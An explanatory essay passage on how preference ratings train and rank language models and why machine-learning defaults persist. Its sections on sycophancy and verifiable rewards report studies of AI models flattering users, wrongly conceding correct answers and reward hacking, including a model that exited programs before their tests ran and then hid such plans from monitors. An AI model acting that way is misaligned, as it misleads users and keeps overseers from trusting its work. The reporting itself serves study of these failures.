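r = β × ln(p_new / p_start) + β × ln Z

The last term cancels because it is the same for every reply to a given e-mail and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. The rest comes from the language model itself, so the developer can use the reward model's loss without a reward model.

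Suppose two replies each start with a probability of 0.02, and training raises the preferred one to 0.04 and lowers the rejected one to 0.005. The ratios of the new probabilities to the old are 2 and 0.25. Their logarithms are 0.69 and −1.39, a difference of 2.08, which becomes 0.21 when multiplied by a β of 0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the person's choice a probability of 0.55, up from 0.50 before training, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

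DPO removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but kept the human comparisons and the Bradley-Terry assumption. Hamilton and colleagues date much of the Bradley-Terry formula's use in language models from the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues. The simplification may also have a drawback, since *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) cites theoretical and experimental work in which separate reward models performed better than direct methods on examples unlike the training data.

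Researchers have since questioned both parts that DPO kept. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes IPO, which learns from comparisons without assuming a reward model, and KTO, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, gives the formula a better theoretical basis but argues that it is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank replies correctly and an ordinary binary classifier can learn to do that.

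The Bradley-Terry formula was still textbook material in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks readers to derive the Bradley-Terry loss and name its limitations. According to its model answer, the formula does not allow for ties, reduces every quality of a reply to one number, and cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Christiano and colleagues had worked around the problem of ties in 2017 by counting a tie as half a win for each clip.

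## What preference ratings miss, and what has been used instead

When a ferry company's staff compare two replies to a passenger, they may pick one because it is accurate, because it is long or because it takes the passenger's side. The data contain only their choices, so a reward model trained on them can learn to reward any of these qualities.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it should not. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the researchers replied to each correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

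To test whether human choices were to blame, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset and had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted which reply people preferred in 71 per cent of cases. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

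Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 popular misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up.

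Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but when the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of several replies, two of the three kinds they measured declined. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Researchers at Meta have since disputed how much human ratings are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with the user is often correct, since a passenger who complains that the ferry was late may be right. They used a language model to grade how much each reply in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more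 agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement is weak overall, and they often favour agreement where it is deserved. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, a public voting site whose visitors often rewarded support for moral claims that the grader judged wrong. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, and its raters hardly favoured agreement, so the way a developer collects ratings seems to matter. Both studies found a modest lean towards agreement in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and they differ mainly in how much they attribute to that lean.

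Training on a dataset can also make a model sycophantic even when the dataset contains little sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on pairs in which one model wrote the preferred replies and another wrote the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6 per cent of the time. The trained model could still become more sycophantic, depending on which two models had written the pairs. Counting agreeable replies, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, would not reveal this effect.

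### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Clicks are even easier to collect than comparisons, but users who click have no second answer to compare and little reason to check the first. OpenAI did not describe the main signal, so the episode is stronger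 evidence against thumbs ratings than against carefully collected comparisons.

User ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. People who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it followed the user ratings and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

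OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. Better ratings would not necessarily fix that, because the profile takes effect after training.

### Longer answers

Raters also tend to choose longer answers. Length explained part of the improvement in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiments. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over the starting model. However, a language model judged the improvement, and it may also have favoured longer answers.

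One remedy is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. In 2024 Chatbot Arena's operators added the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the formula they used to predict votes. Length had the largest effect. The correction treats the effect of extra length as style, so it can also penalise a model that writes more because the question needs a longer answer.

### Raters who disagree

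Even raters who judge carefully and consistently can produce choices that no single score can represent. Suppose three of the ferry company's staff rank three replies about a cancelled sailing.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Friendly | Detailed |
| Ben | Friendly | Detailed | Brief |
| Carl | Detailed | Brief | Friendly |

Majority preferences can form a cycle. In one example with three raters, Ana and Carl prefer the brief reply to the friendly one, Ana and Ben prefer the friendly reply to the detailed one, and Ben and Carl prefer the detailed reply to the brief one. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry formula gives all three replies the same score and predicts that each comparison will split evenly, although each splits two to one. If three raters ranked three replies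 at random, a cycle would occur about 5.6 per cent of the time.

Even when majority preferences don't form a cycle, a single score can hide what most raters prefer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* that ranking by the Bradley-Terry formula amounts to a *Borda count*, which orders options by the average share of people who prefer each one to its rivals. Adding a weak option can therefore change which of the others comes first, as it can in benchmark rankings that average several tasks. Three of five raters may prefer the brief reply to the friendly one, yet the friendly reply can score higher once a detailed reply is added.

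The friendly reply may be a good compromise, but it leads because of the formula, not because the developers decided to prefer compromises to majorities. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether a rater is expressing a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that better ratings would not be enough, because satisfying preferences is the wrong goal. Their first target is the usual model of how people choose, which includes the Bradley-Terry formula as the case of two options:

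P(choice) is proportional to e^(β × value of the choice)

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. The formula allows for mistakes but assumes they are random, whereas people often err in the same direction. If staff regularly mistake length for thoroughness, a reward model fitted this way will count length as something they value, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

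The other objections are more philosophical. People form preferences from reasons and values, and a choice between two replies does not reveal those reasons. Some values may have no common scale for weighing them against each other. Preferences also change over time and depend on the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that developers align an AI system with the standards of its role, and that everyone affected have a say in those standards. A good ferry clerk, for example, tells a passenger that the last boat has gone even if the passenger would rather hear otherwise.

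There are practical and political reasons to keep preference ratings. Somebody has to judge whether a reply meets the standard, and no automatic test can do this for most conversations. RLHF has also worked well, as InstructGPT showed. The political reason is that standards give power to whoever writes them, and ratings from ordinary users can show when those users disagree with a company's idea of a good answer.

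The two positions are closer than they seem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), following Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, treats a rater's choice as a judgement of whether a reply is good of its kind, rather than as the user's own wish. If so, developers can keep collecting comparisons as evidence of whether a model meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept learning rewards from people for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Their argument is strong against making the rating itself the goal, but much weaker against using ratings as one source of evidence.

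### Chatbot Arena

The best-known use of preference comparisons outside training is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

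The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, counting each tie as half a win for each model. It reports the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. The top models often have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a specially chosen 0.003 per cent of the votes could change which model came first.

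*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

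Arena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would fall towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was noise.

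But a company that publishes only its best score exploits this noise. If those margins were the usual 95 per cent intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That is far below 100 but enough to gain several places. New votes would correct this error, so the operators are right that luck alone cannot keep a model at the top.

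A company may also gain by choosing a version that suits Arena's voters. The Llama 4 version that did well on the site was not the one Meta released to the public. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). They also defended the practice in general, saying in a public statement quoted by The Decoder that it is a good thing if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that goal. Willison objected that the operators had not answered the complaint about picking the best of many hidden scores.

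The rules have only partly changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Arena's customers include the developers it ranks, and its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

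### AI feedback guided by written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the human raters with a language model. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own replies against these principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of new replies. A judge model reads each pair along with a principle. For example, if a passenger has asked how to travel without a ticket, the principle might be to choose the reply less likely to encourage a crime. The probability the judge gives to each choice becomes training data for a reward model, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

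This meant people no longer had to compare harmful replies, which is unpleasant and expensive work, but they still wrote the principles and compared replies for helpfulness. Anthropic trained the reward model on about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Claude 2's reward model, the one in the sycophancy experiments, was trained on the same two kinds of comparison.

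With too much training, the model began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile questions. An AI judge's faults can also affect every reply it scores, whereas a careless human rater affects only a few. But a developer can correct the judge by rewriting its instructions. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic replies.

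Written principles have since become central to how companies describe their aims. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidance for models around five values and dropped much of its detailed advice on style. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as what is ordinarily the clearest signal of it. This resembles the role-based standard in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, except that OpenAI wrote it instead of negotiating it with everyone affected. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, because more capable models will need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

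### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. A reward based on such a check is called a *verifiable reward*. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, call training with these rewards a guess-and-check procedure. The model makes several attempts, software checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

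In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, a model it had trained from a pretrained base with rewards based only on checks of the answer and its format. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model because it expected the language model to find ways to exploit one.

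R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, but this time human preference for length played no part. Tsilivis and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple task, deciding whether a string of 1s and −1s contains an even or odd number of −1s. Suppose a pretrained model writes out its working a quarter of the time and is always right when it does. The rest of the time it guesses, and is right half the time. In 100 attempts, it gives 25 long correct answers and 37.5 short ones, so 40 per cent of its correct answers are long. If training on those answers makes the model write out its working 40 per cent of the time, the next round raises the share to 57 per cent and the one after that to 73. The reward does not depend on length, but answers grow longer because the model is right more often when it writes out its working.

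Verifiable rewards remove human opinion from the scoring, but people still have to choose the problems, supply the correct answers and write the tests. The checks also don't measure some qualities that matter, such as readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. It also brought back reward models for general requests, where there was no correct answer to check.

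The characteristic failure is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to make its program exit before the tests ran, which the software recorded as a pass. The researchers could catch this because the model wrote out its plan first. When they penalised it for such plans, it learned to cheat without writing them down. A stricter test would have stopped this trick, but developers have to find each loophole before they can close it.

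### Graded rubrics

Most requests fall between a mathematics problem and a matter of taste. To score responses to these, developers have turned to *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. A rubric for a question about the last ferry might give five points for the correct time and two for mentioning a cancellation, and subtract five for inventing a sailing. The total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training for medical and scientific questions.

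A rubric replaces the rater's overall impression with separate judgements that others can inspect and dispute, but it depends heavily on who writes the criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 medical conversations, and 262 doctors helped to write its more than 48,000 criteria. A developer can have a language model write the criteria instead, but then has to trust that the model's criteria describe a good answer.

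Training a model on rubrics can bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, into rubrics, then trained a small Llama model on them for 1,000 steps. Rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. So training on a rubric can produce flattery even when no human rater has preferred it, but the experiment does not show that ordinary rubrics have this effect.

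### Scores in place of help

According to Forbes Australia, Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. That concern applies to automatic checks and rubrics as much as to human ratings. The timing is his own forecast, but experiments like OpenAI's support the narrower claim that models learn to exploit their graders.

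It is hard to tell how much developers still depend on human comparisons. Meta collected about 1.4 million of them for Llama 2 in 2023. DeepSeek's revised paper on R1, published in September 2025, reports only 66,000 preference pairs for the helpfulness reward model, all labeled by one of the company's own language models. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer encouraged reward hacking. No comparable figures seem to be public for the leading models of late 2026. In 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals included correctness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec and whether users like an answer, but it did not give their weights.

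## Competing explanations of why defaults persist

Defaults such as BLEU, Adam and preference ratings each have their own history, but some researchers have proposed four causes that may apply across machine learning. A default may be better than its rivals, it may suit the available computers and software, replacing it may take too much time or money, or keeping it may help people's careers or win them company funding. These causes can act together, but each leads us to expect something different.

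| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Merit | Rivals lose fair comparisons, and fall further behind as computing power grows |
| Hardware and software fit | Methods spread once chips that suit them become cheap |
| Switching costs | Rivals catch up when somebody gives them comparable time and tools |
| Incentives | Researchers drop methods that are hard to publish or sell, even promising ones |

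### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that defaults persist on merit is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power have worked better than methods built on human knowledge of a task. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which would leave adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

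Suppose a program built on expert rules scores 70 per cent on a test and gains 1 point each time computing power doubles, while a general learning method scores 50 per cent and gains 4 points. The general method takes the lead at the seventh doubling, by 78 to 77. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes 14 years, so a researcher with a three-year grant would get higher scores with the expert rules.

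Sutton gives the example of the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Similarly, hidden Markov models beat hand-written rules in DARPA's speech contests. *Bitter lesson*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. The review shows which methods researchers chose, but not how the alternatives would have performed. The entry also cites a direct comparison in which general techniques for stabilising training beat improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

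Falling costs only partly explain the growth in computation. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reproduces OpenAI's estimate that the computation behind landmark results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. At the later rate, computation doubles about seven times in two years. Chips did not improve that fast, so people also had to choose to buy more of them.

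A default can also become the better method through many small gains. Twenty improvements of 3 per cent each make a method 81 per cent better, enough to beat a neglected rival that started out 30 per cent ahead. The default is then better because people worked on it, as in Arthur's model. Some reported gains, however, are illusory. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, cite metric learning, which trains a network to recognise how similar two items are. A decade of apparent progress there mostly disappeared once researchers allowed for the newer methods' larger computing budgets.

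### Graphics cards and the hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main modern example is the rise of neural networks.

Manufacturers designed graphics cards for video games and film effects, which need the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, which also splits into many small calculations that can run side by side. By the early 2000s neural networks had become unpopular, partly because they trained slowly on ordinary processors and custom parallel chips cost too much. Koch and Peterson date the breakthrough to 2007, when Andrew Ng and his students showed that neural networks trained far faster on graphics cards. Five years later AlexNet won the ImageNet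 contest with 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the 1989 network it resembled. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats with one that did the same job a year later on four graphics cards.

Graphics cards originally suited neural networks by luck, since people who bought them for games had paid for their development. After 2012 the fit was deliberate. Dotan and Milli note that Nvidia advertised one of its later cards as the fastest accelerator for training deep neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) treats this two-way influence between hardware and methods as grounds for optimism, and advises researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make them. But manufacturers are more likely to build chips for methods that already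 have customers.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) acknowledges that the lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on ideas that are practical now. It also warns that chips optimised for Transformers may lead developers to neglect diffusion language models. This is a weak example because most diffusion language models are Transformers and run on the same chips. Researchers also measured these models' disadvantage in arithmetic operations, so a chip that ran the models faster would not remove it.

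### Whether hardware held back capsule networks

Hooker's example of a method that lost the lottery is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues built in 2017. A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length gives the probability that a particular object is present and whose direction encodes the object's position, size and angle. In a photograph of a ferry, a funnel capsule and a hull capsule would each predict where the whole ferry is. If the predictions match, both capsules send more of their output to the ferry capsule. In theory, the network should then recognise a ferry from an unfamiliar angle.

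Hooker took the example from *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, a paper by two Google researchers, Barham and Isard (2019). They found that capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics cards and similar chips, because the software for those chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned routines. A researcher with a new operation can have software generate a routine for it, but when Barham and Isard tried this with a standard operation, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. The researcher can instead assemble the operation from existing routines, but for capsules this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

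This would have slowed capsule research, but the design had deeper problems. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions of it. One typical network had 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, but only about seven were active in the third layer and six in the fourth. In the middle layers, a capsule sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it, almost regardless of the picture, so the network was not assembling parts into wholes. The researchers traced the inactive capsules to gradients that shrank almost to nothing during training. The best capsule network they knew of classified 60 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against about 90 per cent for the best networks of other kinds.

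Faster chips would not have fixed those faults, but they might have helped researchers find them sooner. They might also have helped researchers find a better way to build capsules, since the results concern Hinton's 2017 design and its close relatives rather than capsules in general. Even so, capsules are poor evidence that hardware can keep a good method from succeeding.

Artificial neurons that fire in brief spikes, as biological ones do, may be a better example. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that spiking neurons use much less energy but never caught on, largely because they run poorly on standard hardware. But they also describe a change that hardware limits cannot have prevented. Biological neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together, while artificial ones add first. Copying the biological order would often take a single line of code, yet few people have adopted it.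 Fishman and Hancox-Li think this is because researchers care more about what works than about resemblance to the brain.

### Switching costs and the spread of Transformers

Fishman and Hancox-Li put more weight on the difficulty of departing from a widely used method. Someone who wants to try a different kind of model has to write software that TensorFlow and PyTorch already provide for neural networks. They also can't rely on the intuitions that thousands of people have built up about training neural networks well, and they may struggle to interest anyone in the result. Every new paper on neural networks makes the next one easier and puts the alternatives at a greater disadvantage.

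Google researchers designed the Transformer for translation in 2017. By 2022, Transformers held the top five places on the main ImageNet leaderboard and also led in speech recognition. Some of their success with images came from engineering improvements that also work in other networks. When researchers added several of these improvements to ResNet, the resulting network, ConvNeXt, was competitive with Transformers on large image datasets.

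However, the same history is evidence against strong lock-in. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe how neural networks pushed other methods to the edge of the field around 2015, and how Transformers soon displaced the networks that had dominated vision and language. The field changed its main method twice in about a decade, even though each displaced method had its own experts and software.

Moving from earlier neural networks to Transformers was relatively easy because developers could train them with the same libraries and chips. The difficulty of switching is therefore a better explanation for why few people abandon neural networks than for why so many use Transformers.

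Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers could find out whether another approach is better only by putting similar time and energy into it. This makes their explanation hard to refute, since anyone can say that a failed alternative needed more work.

### Careers, companies and what papers value

Koch and Peterson think the reward system discourages that investment. If reviewers judge a paper by whether it sets a record, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current record holder. Companies have similar reasons to be cautious. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because some improvement was guaranteed while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. Companies also have most of the money. By Koch and Peterson's figures, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while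 the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

To check this account, Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for five approaches to AI from 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013. Their chart shows output on the other approaches staying roughly level. They count this as a decline, writing that these approaches "effectively faded away", because the field as a whole was growing so fast.

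The chart shows a decline in the alternatives' share of papers. If five approaches each produce 100 papers a year and one of them grows to 1,600, each of the others drops from 20 per cent of the total to 5 per cent while still producing 100 papers. The data are therefore consistent with newcomers choosing neural networks while other researchers carried on as before, and they don't show that research on the alternatives stopped. A smaller share can still harm a method that has to compete for students, reviewers and software. The chart also ends in 2018, too early to measure how far Transformers have displaced other networks.

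*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines how researchers justified their work in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, building on past work in 88 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Efficiency appeared in 84 per cent, but low resource use was presented as desirable in only 15 per cent of those papers. More often, efficiency was a way to handle larger models or datasets. Over the decade, the share of papers with a company employee as an author rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

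Pairs of readers independently checked 40 of the papers and agreed on 87 per cent of their judgements, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. The larger limitation is that papers record what their authors expected reviewers to like, so they cannot show that a wish for high scores made anyone abandon a promising alternative.

Dotan and Milli argue that when a type of model becomes popular, people start to judge all models under the conditions that suit it. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four image contests with neural networks, but these wins had far less influence than AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet stood out for its size. Its 2010 contest used about 1.5 million pictures in 1,000 classes, while the better-established PASCAL contest had 19,737 pictures in 20 classes. After AlexNet, researchers increasingly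 expected progress to come from more data and computing power, and tested methods where both were plentiful. In *Making Intelligence* (2023), Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li likewise warn that benchmarks and types of model can reinforce each other.

However, nobody designed ImageNet to favour neural networks. No neural network competed in its first two contests, and sceptics had asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognise one well. The choice of conditions matters most to users with little data, such as the ferry company with its 1,000 e-mails.

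AlexNet's victory fits the merit, hardware and incentive explanations equally well. The network was more accurate, it ran on graphics cards, and it won by the measure that reviewers already used. Nobody can rerun 2012 without cheap graphics cards or without ImageNet to test these explanations, and Hooker admits that it is hard to model what would have happened on different hardware. Smaller questions are easier to settle because researchers can, for example, rebuild a network one feature at a time or train two kinds of model with the same amount of computation.

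### The alchemy speech

Prominent researchers questioned defaults in public, so a lack of criticism does not explain why the defaults persisted. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for a ten-year-old paper on training an earlier kind of model efficiently. Koch and Peterson report that the two used their speech to recall how the conference's "rigor police" had once kept them honest about what they could prove. Rahimi and Recht compared deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) to alchemy, because people could make the networks work without understanding why.

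Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network that AlexNet resembled, was furious, but he didn't dispute that theory lagged behind practice. He argued that abandoning working methods because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joked about the same gap at the end of a 2020 paper on variations of its design, attributing their success to "divine benevolence".

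Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made more specific criticisms in their 2018 paper *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They complained that researchers presented speculation as explanation and credited new designs with gains that came from better tuning. Recht later tested a default himself when he helped rebuild ImageNet's test set.

The field's leaders argued about its habits. LeCun gave a reason for keeping the methods he used, although people can follow a default without one. Many others in the field followed its habits with less reflection. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers rarely criticised the datasets, methods or goals of earlier ones, and many researchers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3.

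### Whether concentration is a mistake

It may be efficient for most of a field to work on one approach. A shared target gives researchers quick, clear feedback, and Koch and Peterson credit shared targets with much of the speed of AI's recent progress. Shared tools also help. Fishman and Hancox-Li, who are mostly critical of the trend, accept that Transformers let vision researchers read papers on language and borrow techniques from them.

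AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural network for predicting the shapes of proteins, effectively solved the task in a prediction contest that biologists had been running for years. But as Koch and Peterson point out, this left biologists no closer to understanding how a protein folds. That may not matter to someone who just needs the shape for drug research.

The main argument against concentrating on default methods is that individual researchers bear the risk of exploring alternatives, while the whole field shares the benefit. Suppose an unfamiliar method has a 5 per cent chance of beating the default. A doctoral student who spends three years on it will probably have little to publish. But if 20 students each try a different method, each with the same independent chance, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. A field can therefore explore too little even when each researcher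 chooses sensibly.

Fishman and Hancox-Li add a reason to keep alternatives that are no better than the default. Scientists in other fields who use machine learning can trust a finding more if several methods lead to it, so they need several methods that work reasonably well. Fishman and Hancox-Li also cite research in which diverse groups solved problems better than groups of individually stronger performers, though they note that experts can beat a diverse group. None of this shows how much diversity a field needs, and Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to say whether concentration produces knowledge better than open-ended research does.

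AI agents that write code and run experiments could make defaults easier to leave. An agent could write a fast graphics-card routine for an unusual operation, which would remove much of the obstacle that Barham and Isard described, and it could try 20 unlikely ideas without anyone risking a career on them. But easier experiments do not by themselves give anyone a reason to leave a default. An agent rewarded for benchmark scores would have the same reason as a cautious student to make small changes to the top-scoring model.
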